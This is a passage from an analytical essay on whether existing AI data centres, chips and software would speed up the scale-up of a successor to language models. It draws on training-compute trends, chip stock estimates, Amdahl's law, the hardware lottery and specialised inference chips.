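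The last two years, from GPT-3 to ChatGPT in November 2022, fit the hardware explanation less well. Training with human feedback made the product usable, and it took little compute compared with pre-training. According to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, this step took 60 units of compute for the largest version, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, so pre-training may well have grown too.

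Suppose the transformer's inventors had had one of today's clusters. A cluster that can deliver 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days could finish GPT-3's pre-training in under eight hours. The inventors would still have had to collect the text, learn how to keep such a large training run stable, think of using human feedback, and decide that any of this was worth doing. From a rough reading of the dates, I think the five years might have shrunk to two or three.

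### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

OpenAI released the first widely used "reasoning model", o1-preview, in September 2024. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to reward an ordinary language model for chains of thought that led to correct answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large gains in mathematics and science to this new kind of training and not to a big increase in training compute. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs and progress of AI.)

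The new stage was cheap at first. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point", at which a powerful new method was still early on its scaling curve, and said companies were working fast to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

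Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, gives the best public estimate of how fast reasoning training grew. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1 and came out four months later. OpenAI did not disclose the amounts, so the analysis uses a comparable model, R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1's reasoning training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the compute DeepSeek had used to pre-train the base model. The largest training runs of the time exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If reasoning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would match the largest runs by 2026 and then slow to the general growth rate of about fourfold a year.

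These figures let us measure a real training overhang. Going from 6 × 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP is an increase of about 170 times. That would take 3.7 years at fourfold growth a year, but takes about nine months at tenfold growth every four months. If R1 is a fair stand-in for o1, existing data centres would have saved nearly three years.

Later events roughly fit the forecast, although companies publish too little to date the meeting point exactly. In July 2025, ten months after o1-preview, xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that the coding-tool company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model.

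The ceiling on training compute also turned out to be lower than many people had assumed. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that the largest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

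Rivals copied the basic method within months. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview, and Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, describes it as the first model to publicly match o1. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* compares an estimate of only about $1 million for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning with the tens of millions that leading companies often spend on pre-training. Amodei expected this easy period to end as companies scaled up this training, and it seems to have ended. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, says that post-training at the frontier is quickly moving out of reach for groups with fewer resources, much as pre-training had by early 2023.

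Copying the method was easier than getting its full benefit. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that large-scale reasoning training caused both speed-ups, with Anthropic's coming about a year later. The usual explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that coding agents had begun to help with its research. If nostalgebraist is right, even a well-funded company with plenty of chips needed about a year to catch up on a method that was publicly known to exist.

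The gains from reasoning models were large. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. At 6 points a year, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 would take more than three and a half years to close. Progress on the index sped up, but without a sudden leap. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributes it to reasoning models.

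Some of this progress relied on a second use of existing hardware, which was running models to produce longer outputs. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which take more compute every time someone runs the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* summarises his argument as implying that a developer would need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match 100 times as much compute at the time of use. Epoch AI replies that this ratio rests on little data and that the cost of any given level of capability falls fast. If Ord is even partly right, a rapid rise in training compute can make the gains from training look larger than they are.

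Progress in reasoning training, then, was limited by ideas until late 2024. OpenAI had reportedly worked on the method since 2023, so even some of the best computing resources in the world did not make the discovery immediate. Once the method worked, shortages of chips or money did not hold it back for long. Epoch AI expected the next limits to be the supply of suitable problems and the many side experiments needed to find which problems and rewards work.

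### An extension of language models

Reasoning training did not replace language models, so the speed of that change may be a poor guide to how long a true successor would take. DeepSeek made R1 by further training a language model it had just finished. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. Most of the knowledge in such models still comes from pre-training on human text, as Transformer points out.

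Pre-training also kept improving afterwards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that pre-training loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Companies now improve both stages together.

The objection is right about the kind of change this was. Reasoning training is a very recent branch on Alexander's tree, and it inherited the trained weights as well as the chips, software and staff. If DeepSeek had counted pre-training as part of the new method, the compute bill would have been about six times higher, which a company with tens of thousands of GPUs could still have afforded. The greater benefit of inheriting the weights was that the base model already understood language and mathematics well enough to solve some of the problems, so there were correct answers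 to reward. A successor that could not start from a language model would need another source of basic competence.

Reasoning training is better evidence about how owners behave. SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI had problems with pre-training during the 18 months when it relied on post-training for gains. This is the nearest thing so far to a small plateau followed by a new method, and OpenAI moved its compute to the new method without losing its investors or closing its data centres. But its product sold well throughout, and a general plateau might be more disruptive.

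### Where to start the clock

Bouchard thinks the history shows much slower change. In the exchange with Byrnes, Bouchard counted 41 years from backpropagation in 1970 to AlexNet in 2011, though the AlexNet contest was in 2012, which makes it 42 years. Bouchard also counted 73 years from the first mathematical account of neural networks in 1943 to the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Bouchard also cites LeCun, who published a plan for human-level AI in 2022 and said two years later that carrying it out would take at least a decade and probably much more.

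Even the history of language models looks slower if it is measured from GPT-1 to AGI. GPT-1 was seven years old when Bouchard wrote, and most people who expected AGI soon thought it was another two to seven years away, which would make the total 9 to 14 years. Bouchard acknowledged that none of these comparisons is clearly the right one and that the case for a slow transition rests on intuition about how AI has progressed.

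Byrnes agrees that the road from the first obscure paper to AGI takes much longer than seven years. He disagrees about the time from the last obscure paper, after which a method becomes impressive enough for outsiders to notice. Many unfashionable research programmes have been running for years or decades, and one of them may already have done most of its slow work. Byrnes guesses that people who wait for a system that uses language and solves problems beyond today's models would then have zero to two years left. This way of measuring is weak because nobody can tell which obscure paper is the last until afterwards.

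Alexander's estimate of the wait for the next discovery depends on a starting date too. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted t years has a probability of

t / (t + x)

of lasting at least x more. The chance of a replacement reaches 50% after another t years and 25% after t/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, gives a little over five. But if deep learning began with the 1986 work on backpropagation, the same formula gives more than thirteen.

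The choice of dates changes the answer enormously:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1970 | AlexNet, 2012 | 42 years | Chips, data and ideas |
| Postcode reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 years | Chips and data |
| General programming of Nvidia's GPUs, 2007 | AlexNet, 2012 | 5 years | Data and ideas |
| Transformer, 2017 | GPT-3, 2020 | 3 years | Engineering and willingness to spend |
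| Transformer, 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years | The same, plus human feedback |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Copying the method |

Backpropagation, Bouchard's longest-running example of a single method, supports the argument for a faster successor more than it first appears to. Its discovery phase was over by 1989 at the latest, so more than half of the 42 years belongs to the scale-up phase, when it lacked chips and data that are now abundant. A method at the same stage today could get a full-scale test as soon as someone with a large cluster took it seriously. In 1989, however, the postcode reader that used backpropagation was one promising program among many, and its results didn't clearly show that it deserved a thousand times more compute than its rivals.

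## How far existing data centres could carry a new method

A research group with a promising small program can now rent, within days, far more computing power than any group could have bought in 1989. How much further the group could go on machines built for language models depends on how many accelerators exist, who is using them and how long they keep working.

### The stock in late 2026

AI chips vary widely in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a Google chip as 2.3 H100s because it does 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or 12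 million if it takes six.

The total sold by late 2026 is probably around 50 million. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, which would turn 20 million into 52 million. Adding up new chips gives a similar answer. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so 2026 would add roughly 33 million more. The two calculations are not independent, because they use much the same sales data. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could also typically be off by a factor of 1.5 either way.

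Growth has slowed, though it is still very fast. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, before settling at the present rate.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the companies best known for language models were using in December 2025. Its median estimates are 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together that is about 6 million, or less than 40% of the chips that were probably running. Some of the rest are used for smaller developers' work, image and video generators, models for biology and robotics, and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. A plateau in language models would leave much of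 this other work unaffected.

Of the AI companies, OpenAI has published the most about its data centres. They had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute to serve users and half for research and development, which includes training. In 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of models it released. Epoch AI reports the same pattern at other companies.

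### From the first transformer to 10^26 FLOP

Suppose that a successor starts as small as the transformer did. Barnett put the original transformer experiments at 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and a training run on the scale of today's leading models takes about 10^26, which is 2.5 million times as much. The compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At that rate the increase would take

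log(2,500,000) / log(4.1) ≈ 10.4 years.

Now suppose that the inventors can use a cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Its total speed is

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

so it could repeat all the original transformer experiments every second. It would reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The assumed speed is reasonable. An H100's peak is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so 4 × 10^14 is about a fifth of the peak. In a similar calculation, Epoch AI assumes 30% of a lower peak, 10^15, which would lengthen the run to 39 days. The example also assumes that the new method can be split across many chips as well as the transformer can. If the new method's early experiments were 100 times larger than the transformer's, the saving would shrink by a little over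 three years.

A cluster of this size is no longer unusual. xAI's Colossus 1 set a record when it reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. If that pace has held, the largest site now has well over a million. The cluster in the example is about 0.2% of the world's stock.

The target is also realistic, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A successor trained at that scale would have about as much compute as some of the best language models, though it might need more to perform as well.

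Existing machines could go somewhat further, up to a limit of around 10^28 FLOP for one run. A site with a million chips would reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days and 10^28 in a little under ten months. Reaching 10^29 FLOP in the same time would need ten million chips, about a fifth of the world's stock, and no single site is close to that size.

Ten years is too long a baseline, however. The transformer's compute grew from 4 × 10^19 to more than 10^26 FLOP in under eight years, faster than the general trend, especially before GPT-3. The 29-day figure covers only one successful run.

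Engineers normally work up to full size in steps, because settings that suit a small model can fail on a large one. If each run were ten times larger than the last, they would need between six and seven steps. All the smaller runs together would take only about a ninth of the compute of the final one, or roughly three more days on the same cluster. Even ten attempts at each smaller size would add only a month.

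The work between the runs takes much longer. People have to interpret each result, fix what went wrong, write software for the next size and collect more data. Hardware also breaks down. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and the software would need to recover from each one automatically.

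Failed ideas also take time. Barnett counted only the experiments described in final papers, so the figure of 4 × 10^19 FLOP excludes whatever the transformer's inventors tried and abandoned, and the earlier research they built on. Later teams often had to use far more compute to check that a published idea still worked at scale.

Past growth rates are a better guide to how long the whole process might take. If a successor grew as fast as reasoning training did, tenfold every three to five months, it would need 19 to 32 months to grow 2.5 million times. But reasoning training had a head start because it built on a finished language model. At the transformer's pace up to GPT-3, about twentyfold a year, the same growth would take about five years. Two to five years is therefore a more believable estimate for the scale-up phase than a month. The transformer took eight years, so existing data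 centres and the experience of using them might save three to six.

### Renting, buying and building

A group without a data centre of its own can get surprisingly far. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a company must wait for different amounts of compute:

| Way of getting compute | Investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
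| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies often rent out hundreds or a few thousand GPUs for weeks or months, with at most a few days' notice. A thousand H100s running for two months would supply about 10^24 FLOP. That is 25,000 times what the transformer's inventors used, or more than seven years of growth in training compute at the usual rate. So a start-up with tens of millions of dollars could rent enough GPUs for most of the scale-up in the worked example, and would need the owners of the giant clusters only for the last factor of a hundred.

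For that last part, an existing data centre saves one or two years of construction. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, but Epoch AI calls that astonishing. A year or two is much less than the ten years implied by the usual growth rate, because that rate reflects what companies have been willing to spend as well as what they could build. Epoch AI argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, since they don't know what it will earn. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, sell the resulting product, and then decide whether to pay for another.

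A company that was certain about a successor could therefore start without a data centre and have a large enough cluster within about two years, as long as the chip factories were still running. But few companies would be certain after only a small experiment. Someone has already paid for the existing machines, so a large test is cheap enough to run before anyone is sure. The run in the example takes 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $170 million at an illustrative rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. A new data centre for the same purpose would cost several billion dollars.

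If a successor needed much more compute than the largest existing sites can supply, its developers would face the same delays as everyone else. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. On present trends OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute in about 2030, but these delays would push that back to about 2035. The analysis covers a company's whole stock, so the compute used for a single training run could grow faster for a while if the company gave it a larger share.

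### Whether the chips would be free

Nobody has large numbers of idle accelerators now. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Anthropic was so short of compute that it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor from a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

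Even if language models stopped improving but stayed this popular, a company could easily divert enough chips from paying customers for a single large run of a new method. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and a $170 million run would take about a third of one percent of that. The many smaller runs and failed attempts beforehand would cost more, but a company of this size could probably afford them.

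A new method could also take compute from research on language models. A plateau would make that research less valuable almost by definition, even if customers used all the other chips. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed in the worked example, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in a little over three days. They are spread over several sites and would not all work on one run, but they could run many experiments.

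A company might instead stop paying for these chips, or use them to serve more customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If they gave up chips while demand was as high as it was in 2026, the provider would soon find another tenant, which would probably use the chips to run existing models. The research half of the fleet would therefore help a successor most if the companies that already control it kept it for research.

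If a leading developer went bankrupt, little compute would be lost. The cloud companies that own the chips have other large businesses, and they would have good reason to keep the machines running as long as the rent covered electricity and maintenance.

### How long chips, buildings and power connections last

Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of a data-centre GPU at three to six years, and notes elsewhere that the exact figures are disputed. Companies also assume different lifespans in their accounts. From the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its figure for some of its servers to five and a half.

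Chips drop out of the largest training runs before they stop working. For leading designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). These figures count from a design's release, so a chip bought two years later spent less time at the frontier. Companies switch to newer chips mainly because they do more work per dollar and per watt. If a plateau led companies to stop buying new chips, the old ones would remain the best available and could be used for training until they wore out.

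Rental agreements also suggest that older chips keep their value when compute is scarce. Colossus 1 had been open for more than a year and a half when Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. The deal is weak evidence about prices in a slump, when owners would be competing for customers.

The stock has grown 2.6-fold a year, so about 62% of the world's capacity is less than a year old and 85% is less than two years old. If sales stopped suddenly and every chip lasted exactly five years, 85% of the capacity would still be working after three years, 62% after four and none after five. If chips lasted three years, the last ones would fail two years sooner. In practice, chips would fail at different ages, and some owners would buy replacements. The run in the worked example needs only 0.2% of the stock, so it would remain possible until nearly all the large clusters had closed.

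People who think an AI crash would leave something useful behind often compare it with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. Many then failed, including Global Crossing and WorldCom, which both filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Most of the new fibre was still unused, but it stayed in the ground and later carried a large share of the growth in internet traffic.

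Surplus fibre was unusually useful because a cable can last for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at either end. An idle accelerator, by contrast, becomes a worse investment every year. Computation per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, and energy efficiency has improved nearly as fast. At that rate, a new chip does about four times as much work for the same money and electricity as one from five years earlier.

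The buildings and power connections are much more like the fibre. A data-centre shell, a substation and a grid link can outlast several generations of chips. They also take the longest to build. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years, whereas a company can usually buy tens of thousands of GPUs in about half a year. If somebody found a successor after the present chips had worn out, its developers could refill the old buildings with new chips in months, unless other industries had taken over the power supply.

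A long search would therefore not undo the advantage in compute. If the discovery phase lasted fifteen years and computation per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute, and a run that would cost $170 million today would cost less than $3 million. This is Sandberg's old point that hardware gets ahead when software develops slowly. But chips might improve more slowly if AI companies stopped buying them, a risk raised in Heninger's survey.

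### Cheap compute after a market crash

Some people on AI safety forums have argued that a crash could speed up the search for a successor. If users lost interest in language models, or some companies stopped training them, the price of compute would collapse. The remaining research teams would have cheap compute for at least the three years or so that GPUs last. Many of their researchers would have concluded that training ever larger transformers on internet text was a dead end. Without pressure from managers and investors to release products, they could follow their own curiosity and might find architectures that need less compute and data.

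The same crash might keep the established companies in business. Once the data centres exist, competition could push rental prices down towards the cost of electricity and upkeep. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could cut back on training, sell their existing models more cheaply, and wait for investors to return.

Rental prices could fall very far. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much electricity as its chips alone, so the 29-day run in the worked example would consume about 97,000 megawatt-hours. At an illustrative $70 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $7 million, compared with $170 million for the run at the rental price used above. Staff, repairs and some profit for the owner would add to that, but a university consortium or a medium-sized company could conceivably pay for a run of this size.

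Three years is a fair estimate of how long this would last, perhaps slightly cautious, because most of the chips would be nearly new. The collapse in demand is more doubtful. Compute would become cheap only if people used language models much less, or if companies had ordered far more chips than their customers needed. A plateau alone need not cause either. Lower prices would also attract new uses, which would absorb some of the surplus. And a crash would reduce research teams' budgets as well as their costs, so some teams would disappear before they could use the cheaper compute.

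Existing data centres would certainly have enough compute for small and medium-sized tests. Barnett found that the compute used in experiments behind new pre-training techniques grows about 2.5-fold each year. If that continues, a typical experiment will need about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, excluding techniques that need almost no compute. One percent of the world's accelerators could run about 6,000 tests of that size in a year. There are probably far fewer serious proposals for replacing language models, so even with a modest surplus of chips, researchers would be limited mainly by their ideas and the time needed to turn them into working programs.

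## Whether chips, software and data for language models would suit another method

The 29-day run in the worked example depends on the assumption that a new method could spread its work over 100,000 chips as well as a transformer does. Probably only some of the methods that researchers propose as successors could do this. Each would also need its own software and data, and language-model companies have only some of it.

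### What accelerators do well and badly

An accelerator is fast because thousands of its circuits do the same thing at once. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (2026), which compares graphics chips from four makers, attributes this design to energy use. Fetching an instruction takes 10 to 100 times as much energy as one arithmetic operation, so a chip saves power by fetching each instruction once and applying it to a group of numbers. On Nvidia's chips, groups of 32 threads (strands of the same program) execute the same instruction at the same time.

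Multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers) suits this design very well. Each cell of the answer can be computed independently with the same steps of multiplying and adding, and the chip can read its memory in long, regular blocks. Most of a transformer's work is such multiplication, and processing many examples at once just makes the matrices bigger.

Programs that branch leave much of the chip idle. The chip runs threads in groups of 32. If half of a group needs one instruction and half needs another, the chip runs the two in turn, with half the threads switched off each time, so the work takes twice as long. If all 32 threads take different paths, it takes up to 32 times as long. Irregular memory access also wastes capacity, because a program that follows links through a large graph of facts has to read each item to find the location of the next, and the arithmetic circuits sit idle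 during each read.

Long serial chains like the LSTM's are the hardest problem to fix. Such networks have to wait for each result before starting the next step, and Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *M²RNN* that they also have a second disadvantage on GPUs. A GPU divides each matrix multiplication among its many processors, but at the next step each processor needs numbers that the others have just produced. The chip therefore has to write everything to main memory and read it back for every word.

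### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, gives the limit on what extra chips can do. If a share s of the work has to run in sequence and N chips divide the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N).

If 1% of the work is serial, 100 chips speed up the job about 50-fold, 10,000 chips speed it up about 99-fold, and no number of chips can speed it up more than 100-fold. A job would get at least half of the ideal speedup from 100,000 chips only if its serial share were no more than about 0.001%.

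The law is less severe in practice because it applies to a job of fixed size, and a company with more chips usually trains a bigger model on bigger batches, which adds parallel work without adding steps. If a language model needs 300,000 weight updates in 29 days, each update can take about eight seconds, long enough for 100,000 chips to process a batch and exchange their results. A method of the kind Gwern imagined, with a billion sequential updates, would have to complete each one in 2.5 milliseconds to finish in the same time. At a tenth of a second each, the run would take more than three years, however many chips the company owned.

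Even a method like that could benefit from a large stock of chips. If one experiment fits on one chip, 100,000 chips can run 100,000 different experiments at once. The existing data centres would then help more with discovering the method than with scaling it up. For a successor that resembled the transformer, they would probably help more with scaling up.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many important problems are serial by nature. They compare them to a hard Sudoku, where extra people can't help much because each blank depends on the others. Their examples include predicting how colliding bodies move and making a sequence of decisions. They prove that, in some sequential decision problems, making good decisions requires serial computation. A successor designed to plan in the physical world might therefore need serial computation, which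 GPUs do badly.

The proofs concern worst cases, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and a parallel method may give a good enough approximate answer. Language models can also get round the limit by using a chain of thought, which adds serial steps when the model runs while pre-training stays parallel. A successor could perhaps do the same.

### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning fared poorly for decades because it didn't suit the available hardware, then succeeded once researchers gained access to graphics chips (GPUs). Hooker's more recent examples of ideas that lost out include the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together.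 Its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the transformer's fit with GPUs led to more benchmarks, larger versions, better tools and more investment, until its dominance could look theoretically necessary. The paper also cautions that the transformer's luck with hardware does not prove that any alternative was superior.

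In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe how researchers now convert many kinds of problems into chains of matrix multiplications, because anything in that form benefits immediately from decades of engineering. They point out that nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can be converted so neatly. They also acknowledge that if everyone improves the same kind of machine, the improvements accumulate and ideas compete on more equal terms.

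One reply to worries about fit, supported by the hardware lottery, is that researchers will choose a successor that suits the chips they have. A method that needed a completely different machine would rarely be tested at scale, so the method that eventually replaced language models would very likely be able to use their data centres. This makes the second premise, about carry-over, more plausible than it would be if successors appeared at random.

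But this selection also weakens the fourth premise. If researchers consider only methods that run well on GPUs, the search will take longer when the best ideas are not among them. Researchers may also reject a good idea because it ran slowly and its first tests were therefore small. Hooker argues that this has already happened, and that hardware has made successful ideas look like failures.

A moderately poor fit would matter less than this suggests. Suppose a method runs a hundred times less efficiently on GPUs than the transformer does, but its work can be split across many chips. The 100,000-chip cluster in the worked example would then be worth about 1,000 well-used chips, compared with the eight that the transformer's inventors had. At the usual growth rate of training compute, the hundredfold loss of efficiency would cancel a little over three of the ten years that the cluster would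 otherwise save.

### Redesigning a method to fit the chips

Researchers can also change a method until it fits. For example, in *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) at Apple found a way for two similar serial networks, the LSTM and the GRU, to process a whole passage at once.

ParaRNN treats the network's memory state after each word as an unknown in one large set of equations. It guesses every state, measures how badly the guesses violate the equations, and corrects them all together. Each correction is a linear problem, which a GPU can solve in about log₂(L) steps for a passage of L words. For 2,048 words, that is 11 steps instead of 2,048. Three rounds of correction were enough in every case that Danieli and colleagues tested. Their program ran up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step version. They also trained networks with 7 billion parameters that predicted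 text about as well as transformers of similar size.

ParaRNN had to simplify the networks to achieve this. The corrections require a table of how each part of the memory affects every other part, and calculating the full table for a large memory takes far too much computation. ParaRNN therefore redesigned the networks to leave most of the table empty. Mishra and colleagues object that this stops the units of memory from mixing and substantially reduces what the network can compute. The main reason to want serial networks is that they can compute more, so ParaRNN gives up part of that benefit to gain speed.

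Mishra and colleagues tried a different compromise. They kept the serial steps but made the memory a matrix instead of a single row of numbers, so that each step became a dense multiplication of the kind GPUs do well. *ParaTTT* (2026) notes that training still has to go through the passage in order. Mishra and colleagues therefore used the new layers sparingly. Replacing one layer of an existing network improved accuracy about as much as replacing many, and hardly slowed training.

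Training in sequence can also be worth the extra time. In *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, Keiblinger (2025) trained a network with LSTM layers on long recordings of programming sessions. Longer recordings took proportionally longer to process, but after a certain point, networks trained on them had a lower loss than networks trained on shorter ones for the same elapsed time. On an artificial test that required following a program with many jumps, a single-layer LSTM also handled much longer programs than transformers did.

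None of these experiments came close to the scale of a leading language model, but they make it more likely that a partly serial method could come into use gradually in existing data centres, as a few slow layers inside a network that otherwise suits the chips.

### Chips that only run language models

GPUs are general enough that a new method can usually run on them somehow. Some newer chips are much less flexible. The start-up Etched first designed a chip, Sohu, that could run only transformers. According to TechRadar, it could not run LSTMs or convolutional networks such as AlexNet. The start-up Taalas has gone further and wired the weights of one small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, into a chip. Ljubisa Bajic of Taalas writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip is nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative. AMD, a large maker of GPUs, agreed to buy Taalas in August (AMD,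 2026).

OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, is more flexible, since it should work with all language models. But OpenAI (2026) describes it as a "blank-slate design" for running such models, not as a general-purpose accelerator. The company plans to install it at gigawatt scale, starting by the end of 2026. OpenAI's data centres totalled 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so these chips could become a large share of its fleet.

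Chip designers have a strong incentive to specialise. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a design for a chip built around a single network architecture, estimates that the arithmetic a token needs takes a fraction of a percent of the resources a GPU uses to process it. Most of the rest goes to moving data and keeping the chip general. The design has yet to be manufactured, so its savings are only projected.

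These chips run finished models, and companies would still have their GPUs and TPUs for training. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, warns that highly specialised chips risk becoming obsolete as model architectures change. But if language models plateaued and stopped changing, that risk would shrink, and owners would have good reason to replace worn-out GPUs with cheaper, single-purpose chips. Each year, less of the hardware would then suit another method, even if total compute kept growing.

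So far the market has moved only partly in this direction. Etched abandoned its original plan and now makes chips that support a variety of architectures, according to *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The company's first customer installed a single rack of these chips in July 2026.

The same companies have shown that new chips can arrive faster than they used to. Hooker estimated that developing a chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. OpenAI and its partner Broadcom took nine months from the first design of Jalapeño to the version they sent for manufacturing, and Taalas says it can turn a model it has never seen into a chip in two months. If a successor needed its own hardware, the delay might be a year or two. But these chips were designed for a familiar kind of model. Etched took three years to deliver its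 first rack, and SemiAnalysis notes that larger and more recent models are harder to get working on a new chip.

### What the main candidates would ask of the chips

A world model predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an action. LeCun's version uses an architecture called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). One part compresses a video into an abstract summary, and another predicts the summary of what is missing or comes next. The system doesn't predict individual pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun wants to combine this with a second system that takes actions and learns from their results. Transformer reports that a robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the idea, learned to move objects it had not seen before.

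Present JEPA models use transformers and run well on GPUs, but later ones might not. Liu and colleagues point out that a video model must either keep track of objects after they leave the frame or reconstruct the whole chain of events since then. Keeping track means updating a record of the scene frame by frame, and these updates can't run in parallel because each depends on the one before.

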